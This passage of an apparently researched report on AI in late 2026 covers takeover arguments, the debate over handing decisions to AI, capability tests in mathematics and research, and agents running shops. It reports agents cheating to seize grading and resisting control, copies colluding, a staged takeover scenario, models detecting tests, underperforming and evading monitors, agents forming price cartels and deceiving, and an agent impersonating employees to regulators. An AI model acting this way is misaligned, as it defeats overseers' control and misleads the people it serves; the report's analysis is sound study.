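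It is less certain how capable AI agents will be. Christiano expects rapid improvement mainly because AI produced more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and he thinks machine learning research is similar, though he accepts that it is messier and depends more on compute. Success in mathematics is therefore an imperfect guide to how fast AI research could speed up.

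The second premise starts from how companies train agents. Training rewards high scores, and Christiano says that models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The best way to get a high score on a very hard task may be to take control of the grading. An agent that did this would have a reason to stop people from regaining control of it.

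In his post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz finds this plausible but lists other ways it could end. The AI might stop once it had its reward or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many people doubt such an incident could snowball into a takeover. Christiano compares the process to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but says that those agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those two steps separate cheating from a takeover, so the attack is evidence for only the early part of Christiano's argument.

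In a debate, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people if they vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice. Patel (2026) calls this an important crux in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A model's politeness in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do when it could gain a lot by cheating, and cheating in a test is also weak evidence that it would try to rule people.

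AI agents with the same weights can have different aims, just as two copies of a chess program oppose each other when they play. If each agent pursues its own score, copies will cooperate only when doing so raises all their scores, as joint control of the grading might. People could then find it very hard to turn the copies against each other, because anything they could offer one copy, the others would also want.

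Whether people could stop the agents depends partly on where the agents run. A million copies would need 50,000 accelerators in the earlier example, or 200,000 if memory limited each chip to five copies. Agents that escaped onto stolen computing capacity would struggle to hide that much use. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines a scenario from Christiano's interview in which the agents avoid this problem. A group of agents inside an AI company first gains control of the company, then sends out billions of copies that take over internet infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government.

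People could still cut the power, although that would also shut down whatever else ran on the same computers. A shutdown will do more harm as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI. The agents would also be vulnerable, because their data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. Unless the agents had enough robots, they would have to persuade or force people to supply these, and a takeover that depended on human workers would be easier to resist.

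### Christiano's odds

Christiano gives several probabilities, and each answers a different question.

| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | Development continues without slowing | About 1 in 3 |
| Loss of control within a year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| Loss of control within a year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
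| AI takeover, no date given | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Something like a coin flip |
| AI takeover within three years | Realistic policy responses | "High risk", with no number |

The coin flip assumes that companies develop AI in the fastest possible way. He does not expect them to, so he hopes the real chance is much lower. The estimates are reasonably consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and people would lose control of it half the time, the chance of losing control within the year is about 17%.

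Christiano says that he has no quantitative model or comparable past events from which to calculate a rate, and that any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion. His statements show how worried a well-informed specialist is, but they are no substitute for evidence about the four premises.

Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Companies could have a better chance of success by combining several approaches. Christiano wants them to pause improvements to algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, a country such as China could steal a dangerous system, and slowing down would become too risky for the company that built it. Mowshowitz agrees that theft is a serious danger, but thinks people worry far too much about rivals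 catching up on their own.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People could give power to AI systems voluntarily, so the systems would not need to seize it. On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios described a consensus among some employees that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) adds that an Anthropic product slide from several years earlier described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

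Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if the promise were true. He said the same argument applies word for word to government by AI.

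He considers the automation of particular tasks separately, and his view of it is mixed. He thinks letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs could save many lives, but that society may want to limit how far AI builds its own successors and slow some uses that threaten jobs. He said Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

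Unnamed sources and one old slide suggest that some people at Anthropic have held this view, but the published evidence does not show that the company plans a handover. Dean Ball told Axios that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people who expect a handover don't always think it would be good. Mowshowitz, in a later post on thezvi, says that Anthropic's plan for avoiding a handover is "No Plan".

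Other AI executives spoke against handing society over to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept such a handover. Amodei accused rivals of repeating these slogans without making their products any different. All these companies are competing for customers and political support, and Amodei points out that they all sell models that automate more and more tasks.

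Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is harder to maintain than he suggests. If one agent drafted a regulation, another estimated its costs and a third answered the objections before a minister signed it, the agents would have done most of the governing by doing separate tasks. Amodei also says that many decisions about automation belong to individuals, companies and governments acting separately. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence through such separate decisions. Amodei's reply therefore rules out an open transfer of power but not a gradual one.

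NDTV's *Surrendering Human Control To AI?* notes that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, which raises the question of whether people can still follow the work. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted on whether to build AGI. Companies may ask the public how their models should behave, but they have already made the most important decision, whether to build AGI, themselves.

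### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject many of the assumptions behind all three arguments. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human control. In a later guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

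Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into three stages: advances in methods, products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Hospitals and courts have good reason to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can do great harm. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have decades to adjust laws and institutions.

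Gradual disempowerment could take decades, so it could still happen if people adopt AI agents slowly, but they would have more chances to respond. Slow adoption offers less protection against a takeover that starts inside an AI company. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes suggests that a company adopts AI quickly when it makes the tool itself and can easily test the results. Agents could also attack a computer network whose owner hasn't adopted them.

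Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence matters less than power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They say people are powerful because of their tools and institutions, and AI adds to those tools. They doubt that AI would greatly outperform trained people with simple software at predicting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Christiano, by contrast, lists politics and persuasion among the advantages AI would have in a conflict, along with hacking, robots and new weapons.

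Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will give AI important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones. A system that badly misread its instructions would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid. This argument works well for ordinary faults, but less well for a model that behaves well only when people are watching, because such a model would pass the early trials. They answer that safety should not depend on the model alone. Engineers can limit what a system may do, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, as they already do with other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

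For the same reason, they doubt that competition pushes out human oversight. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its permission to operate in California after an accident, while its more cautious competitor Waymo expanded. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push out oversight when the harm is less visible than a car crash. If people slowly lose influence over government, for example, there is no single accident to investigate.

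The two sides agree more about coups. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power, and Davidson and his co-authors fear the same result from exclusive access. The two sides disagree about how likely any group is to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

| Disputed premise | Those who expect people could lose power | Narayanan and Kapoor |
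|---|---|---|
| Competition drives out human oversight | Organisations that keep it fall behind | Regulators and customers punish unsafe automation |
| Superior intelligence brings superior power | Agents could outdo people at hacking, persuasion and weapons development | Power also needs resources and permission, and people can use AI too |
| AI with harmful aims could reach a powerful position | It could hide its aims, or seize the position | It would have to prove reliable first, and outside controls would limit it |
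| People would have too little time to react | AI research could speed up within months | Change would spread through society over decades |

The disagreement narrowed in late 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and other AI 2027 authors. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance therefore depends on strong AGI arriving slowly or not at all.

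## Tests of AI agents against human experts

Researchers can test Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI's skill at persuasion and prediction by giving AI systems and human experts the same tasks. By November 2026, AI had beaten leading experts at some tasks with a clear measure of success and helped prove theorems that nobody had proved without it. It did much worse at tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a useful test.

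### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit, and the institute offers $1 million for settling it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that a flow can break down in this way in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid.

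About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 41 tokens a second per agent, close to the 50 assumed in the earlier example of a million accelerators. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in a working day, the agents did about 540,000 working days of human thinking. Large groups of agents can therefore make progress on at least some very hard problems, although nobody has shown that 1,000 agents would not have been enough for this one.

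Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from basic axioms. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, but IBTimes Australia noted that nobody had yet independently verified the proof.

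On the same day, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three results about related fluid equations. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that they had Lean-verified proofs of all three and held back a fourth result because its verification had not finished. They had used AI to extend a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began.

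Alpöge announced a bigger result on 20 November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

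The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day later. They list four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib and not an easier one.
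4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them. This precaution is sensible when an AI system has written much of the code, because models sometimes cheat to get a high score. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is also unlikely to appear in the others.

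The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of a more general version, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked it separately. He confirmed it for the Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of functions, but the proof does not cover every function for which mathematicians expect the hypothesis to hold.

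| Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|
| Breakdown of a flow under the Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI, in Lean, with no outside verification at the time of the announcement |
| Three results on related fluid equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster, in Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib communities, with several independent checkers |
| Generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | Sutherland, with Lean's kernel and two other checkers |

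A proof can be correct without people understanding it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay institute has not decided whether to award its prize, and its rules require publication followed by at least two years of scrutiny. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports on thezvi. At one line a minute for eight hours a day, a person could read the shorter version in about 160 days, compared with 99 years for the original.

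These results are strong evidence that AI can find mathematical ideas that the best mathematicians had not found. They are weaker evidence that agents can do this unsupervised, because Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. They also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because companies decide which results to announce. In an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a smaller result about the same function, and Anthropic published that result with a Lean proof.

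### Forecasting, games and persuasion

Forecasting contests are hard to cheat in, because nobody knows the answers when the contestants submit their predictions. A system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting news events whose entrants included experienced human forecasters. So AI was competitive with good forecasters by then but had not overtaken the best. The result is too old to show how current systems would do.

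SUS-Bench tests AI models on a social deduction game like Mafia, in which a few players secretly work against the rest and everyone else tries to identify them. Players have to lie convincingly and notice other people's lies. The makers say that more than 250,000 people have played, and that the top five AI models score above the best of them. However, Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) cautions that the makers devised the scale themselves and published the results without peer review. A short game with fixed rules also tests only a small part of strategy. A diplomat or chief executive has to decide which game to play, often waits years to find out whether a decision worked, and deals with people who remember being deceived.

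The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. They also raised nearly three times as much real money in donations as professional canvassers did from similar groups of people.

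The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers would be, because people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up. The results count against the view that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt is specifically about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving to charity is not a clear case of that. Voters and customers also hear from competing persuaders, some of whom could use the same AI.

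### METR's time horizon

Mathematics, games and fundraising each have their own measure of success, so results in them are hard to compare. METR's time horizon puts many different tasks, most of them in software engineering, on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. METR records how long human experts take to complete each task, then runs an AI model on the same tasks and estimates how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

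Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, meaning that it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. Its odds are two to one at six hours and four to one at three hours, so its 80% horizon is three hours. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less. An employer therefore couldn't rely on the model to do 12-hour jobs unsupervised. The horizon measures human time, so the model may finish a task much sooner than a person would.

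*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the values for several leading models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | | at least 16 hours |

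By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range. Later models improved faster in the harder range, which makes the recent acceleration more impressive, if the latest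 estimates are right.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that even the expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026. When a model completes almost every task, it fails too few for METR to measure its limit.

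Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives two further reasons for the uncertainty. There are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and if a model solves six out of ten long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The human times for long tasks are also more often guesses than measurements. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months since o1 at the lower end, and every 2.1 months at the upper end.

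The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon measured for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact averages of successful attempts. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be 5 or 28. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the average time of successful attempts understates the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail.

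On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. The longer tasks make it easier to measure strong models, but timing people on them costs more, so METR will probably have fewer human attempts to rely on.

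### Tests of AI research

In AI research, agents have done best on tasks where the goal is to improve a measured number, such as speed. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains another AI model. Successive versions of Claude went from making the code about 3 times as fast to about 52 times as fast.

The size of the gain also depends on how inefficient the original code was. If a model can make code run 52 times as fast, the original ran at less than 2% of the speed it could have reached. Experts have already worked on AI companies' own training code, so it probably has much less room for improvement. The test shows that Claude has become much better at optimising code, but companies can't expect a similar gain in their own training runs.

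In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

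In the study, the agents were much better at carrying out experiments than at turning them into good research. But two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, since a system that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of such studies. The original authors were also demanding judges, because they knew the questions well and could compare the agents' answers with their own.

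Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) tested automated researchers on a task somewhere between optimising code and writing a paper. The agents had to mitigate ten alignment failures, which are cases of a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend, and 28 human researchers worked alongside them for part of the study. Having people work on the same kind of problem gives a better comparison than asking experts to judge AI's output afterwards. A fix is also easier to score than a paper, because researchers can measure how often the bad behaviour occurs before and after the fix. However, an agent could suppress the behaviour in the test without removing its cause.

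METR's November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Designing good tests is a large part of AI research, because a laboratory that relies on a bad test will improve the wrong thing. An AI system that can't design good tests would still need people to set its goals, even if it wrote and ran every experiment.

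### Trials with programmers

AI has also been tested as an assistant. In an early 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The trial is now mainly useful as evidence that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be wrong.

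METR's follow-up suggests that newer models do speed programmers up. But METR says the same method no longer gives a reliable figure, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, a true saving of 25%. If she leaves out four of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial shows a saving of only 8%.

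Programmers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once. A task that takes two hours instead of one looks like a slowdown, even if the programmer completes three others in the same two hours. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than the one measured in its raw data, and it is redesigning its studies.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

Automatic scoring makes tests cheap to run, and it lets companies train models on very similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the outcome may take years to appear and experts may never agree on it. A model can therefore improve quickly on the tasks in a test without improving as much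 on the work the test is supposed to represent.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Because a computer has to score the answers, the tasks leave less room for value judgements. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the time horizon tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't complete a well-defined task of a given length is unlikely to complete a messier one. The horizon is more useful as a rough upper limit on what a model can do in ordinary work, provided the model performed as well as it could in the tests.

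Benchmark scores can greatly overstate how often experts would accept an agent's work. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems in which a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. At that rate, a model that scored 80% on such a benchmark would produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time without further help. People could ask the agent to revise its work, which might raise the final figure, but they would have to spend time reading the work first.

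OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of its researchers' actual tasks that were estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. These figures imply a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, months after METR had measured 12 hours or more on its own tasks. Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The comparison with METR is imperfect, because OpenAI estimated the human times differently and its researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. But OpenAI's success rates had roughly doubled since March, so agents were also getting better at real research tasks. Rodriguez notes that METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic also applies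 to easily measured tasks.

Tests can also make AI look worse than it is. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the surroundings look fake. A model that recognises a test of ability could deliberately do badly on it. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this and ordinary cheating, but a sufficiently capable model might learn to evade them.

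## Trials of agents running businesses and markets

Running a shop tests an agent on much of what automatic scoring leaves out, such as managing limited cash, dealing with suppliers, and handling customers who want things for free. By November 2026, several companies had put agents in charge of small real businesses. People still did some of the work in all of these businesses, and few had shown a profit.

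### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, let a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Its email tool could not send real messages. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

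Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It priced tungsten cubes, which were popular with the staff, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

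On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next day it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure of researching a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. But Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools at the same time, and customers were starting to tire of asking for discounts, so nobody can tell how much each change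 contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, and discounts fell by about 80%. However, Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this to the clear division of roles, so splitting up the work seems to have helped more than adding a supervisor.

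Some of the remaining errors could have had legal consequences. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which American law has banned since 1958. Claudius offered a customer a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In both cases an employee noticed and stopped it. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked the agent running a machine in their newsroom into giving away the entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports.

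In Anthropic's vending machine project, people delivered the goods, stocked the machines, had to approve purchases, and rescued the agents from bad deals, according to the company's own account. That account doesn't support Lichtenberg's (2026) description, in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, of the project's premise as an agent running a business with no human input.

### Vending-Bench and its simulated year

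Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. The agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and each model's score is the average of five runs. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that an agent starts with $500 and uses 60 to 100 million tokens per run.

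Claude Opus 5 led the rankings in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, or 22 times what it started with. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, so the best model made only 18% of that.

A simulated business is much easier to run than a real one. The agent doesn't have to choose the type of business, deal with a landlord, staff or locked doors, or resist journalists trying to trick it. But researchers can run the same simulated year repeatedly. They can't do this with a real shop, where the location or a newspaper article may affect the results more than the manager's skill.

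In a competitive version of the test, several agents run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. The July round had three contestants, which knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the $11,182 as a result of this contest, but TechFeed makes clear that Opus 5 earned it when running alone.)

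The agents tried to fix prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut both rivals. Unlike the pricing algorithms that Hadfield and Koh describe, language models can propose a cartel in writing, though Sol's undercutting broke this one up almost at once. Agents that meet every day for years have more to lose by cheating each other, so customers can't count on other cartels collapsing this way.

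Good behaviour may also cost an agent money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and showed none of the deception Andon had found in them, but performed worse in the test. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. If this pattern is general, an owner who chose an AI manager by profits alone would tend to get a less honest one. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

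### Andon Labs' shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a $100,000 budget, a corporate credit card and two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone.

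By September Luna had $60,000 left. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers and little that anyone would need. He wrote that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of the AI model's tokens. Rent may also explain much of the loss, since five months' rent comes to $37,500. A human manager with the same lease and budget might have lost money too, and Andon Labs has no comparable shop run by a human.

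Luna's staff use their own judgment as well as doing physical work. One clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still calls Luna a decent manager, because it is flexible when employees need time off.

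In August newspapers reported that Luna had fired a worker. According to Stan's account of the conversation logs, Luna recommended the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Andon Labs is the legal employer of all the staff and guarantees their pay. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

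The company's café in Stockholm did worse. An agent called Mona began with 300,000 kronor and had 18,486 left when a journalist visited in June for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a fall of 94% in under three months. About a month earlier, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* had reported that the café earned 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks. Both reports can be true, because a café can sell a lot and still spend more than it takes in. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put total sales in May at more than $5,700, when less than $5,000 of the budget remained.

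Mona, Andon's AI agent running a café in Stockholm, was able to recruit staff. It advertised on LinkedIn, stated in the first line that an AI was doing the hiring, and chose a man with four years' experience making coffee over applicants with doctorates. It was much worse at tasks that required an understanding of the physical premises. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's list of Mona's mistakes, which includes ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It later arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without considering how the driver would get in. More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

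Baristas make and serve everything, and an Andon employee who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical equipment. Andon also replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partway through, so the café's results can't be credited to either model alone. A barista told Nextgov that after the change Mona became much more of a micromanager, checking stock down to the box and asking why a table had not ordered buns.

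Andon Labs stands to gain from publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except as marketing for the start-up. In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its businesses, which it says can run any company autonomously. But its trials are more credible than most publicity because it has published losses and embarrassing mistakes, and reporters have visited both premises and interviewed the staff.

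### Skyfall AI's acquisitions

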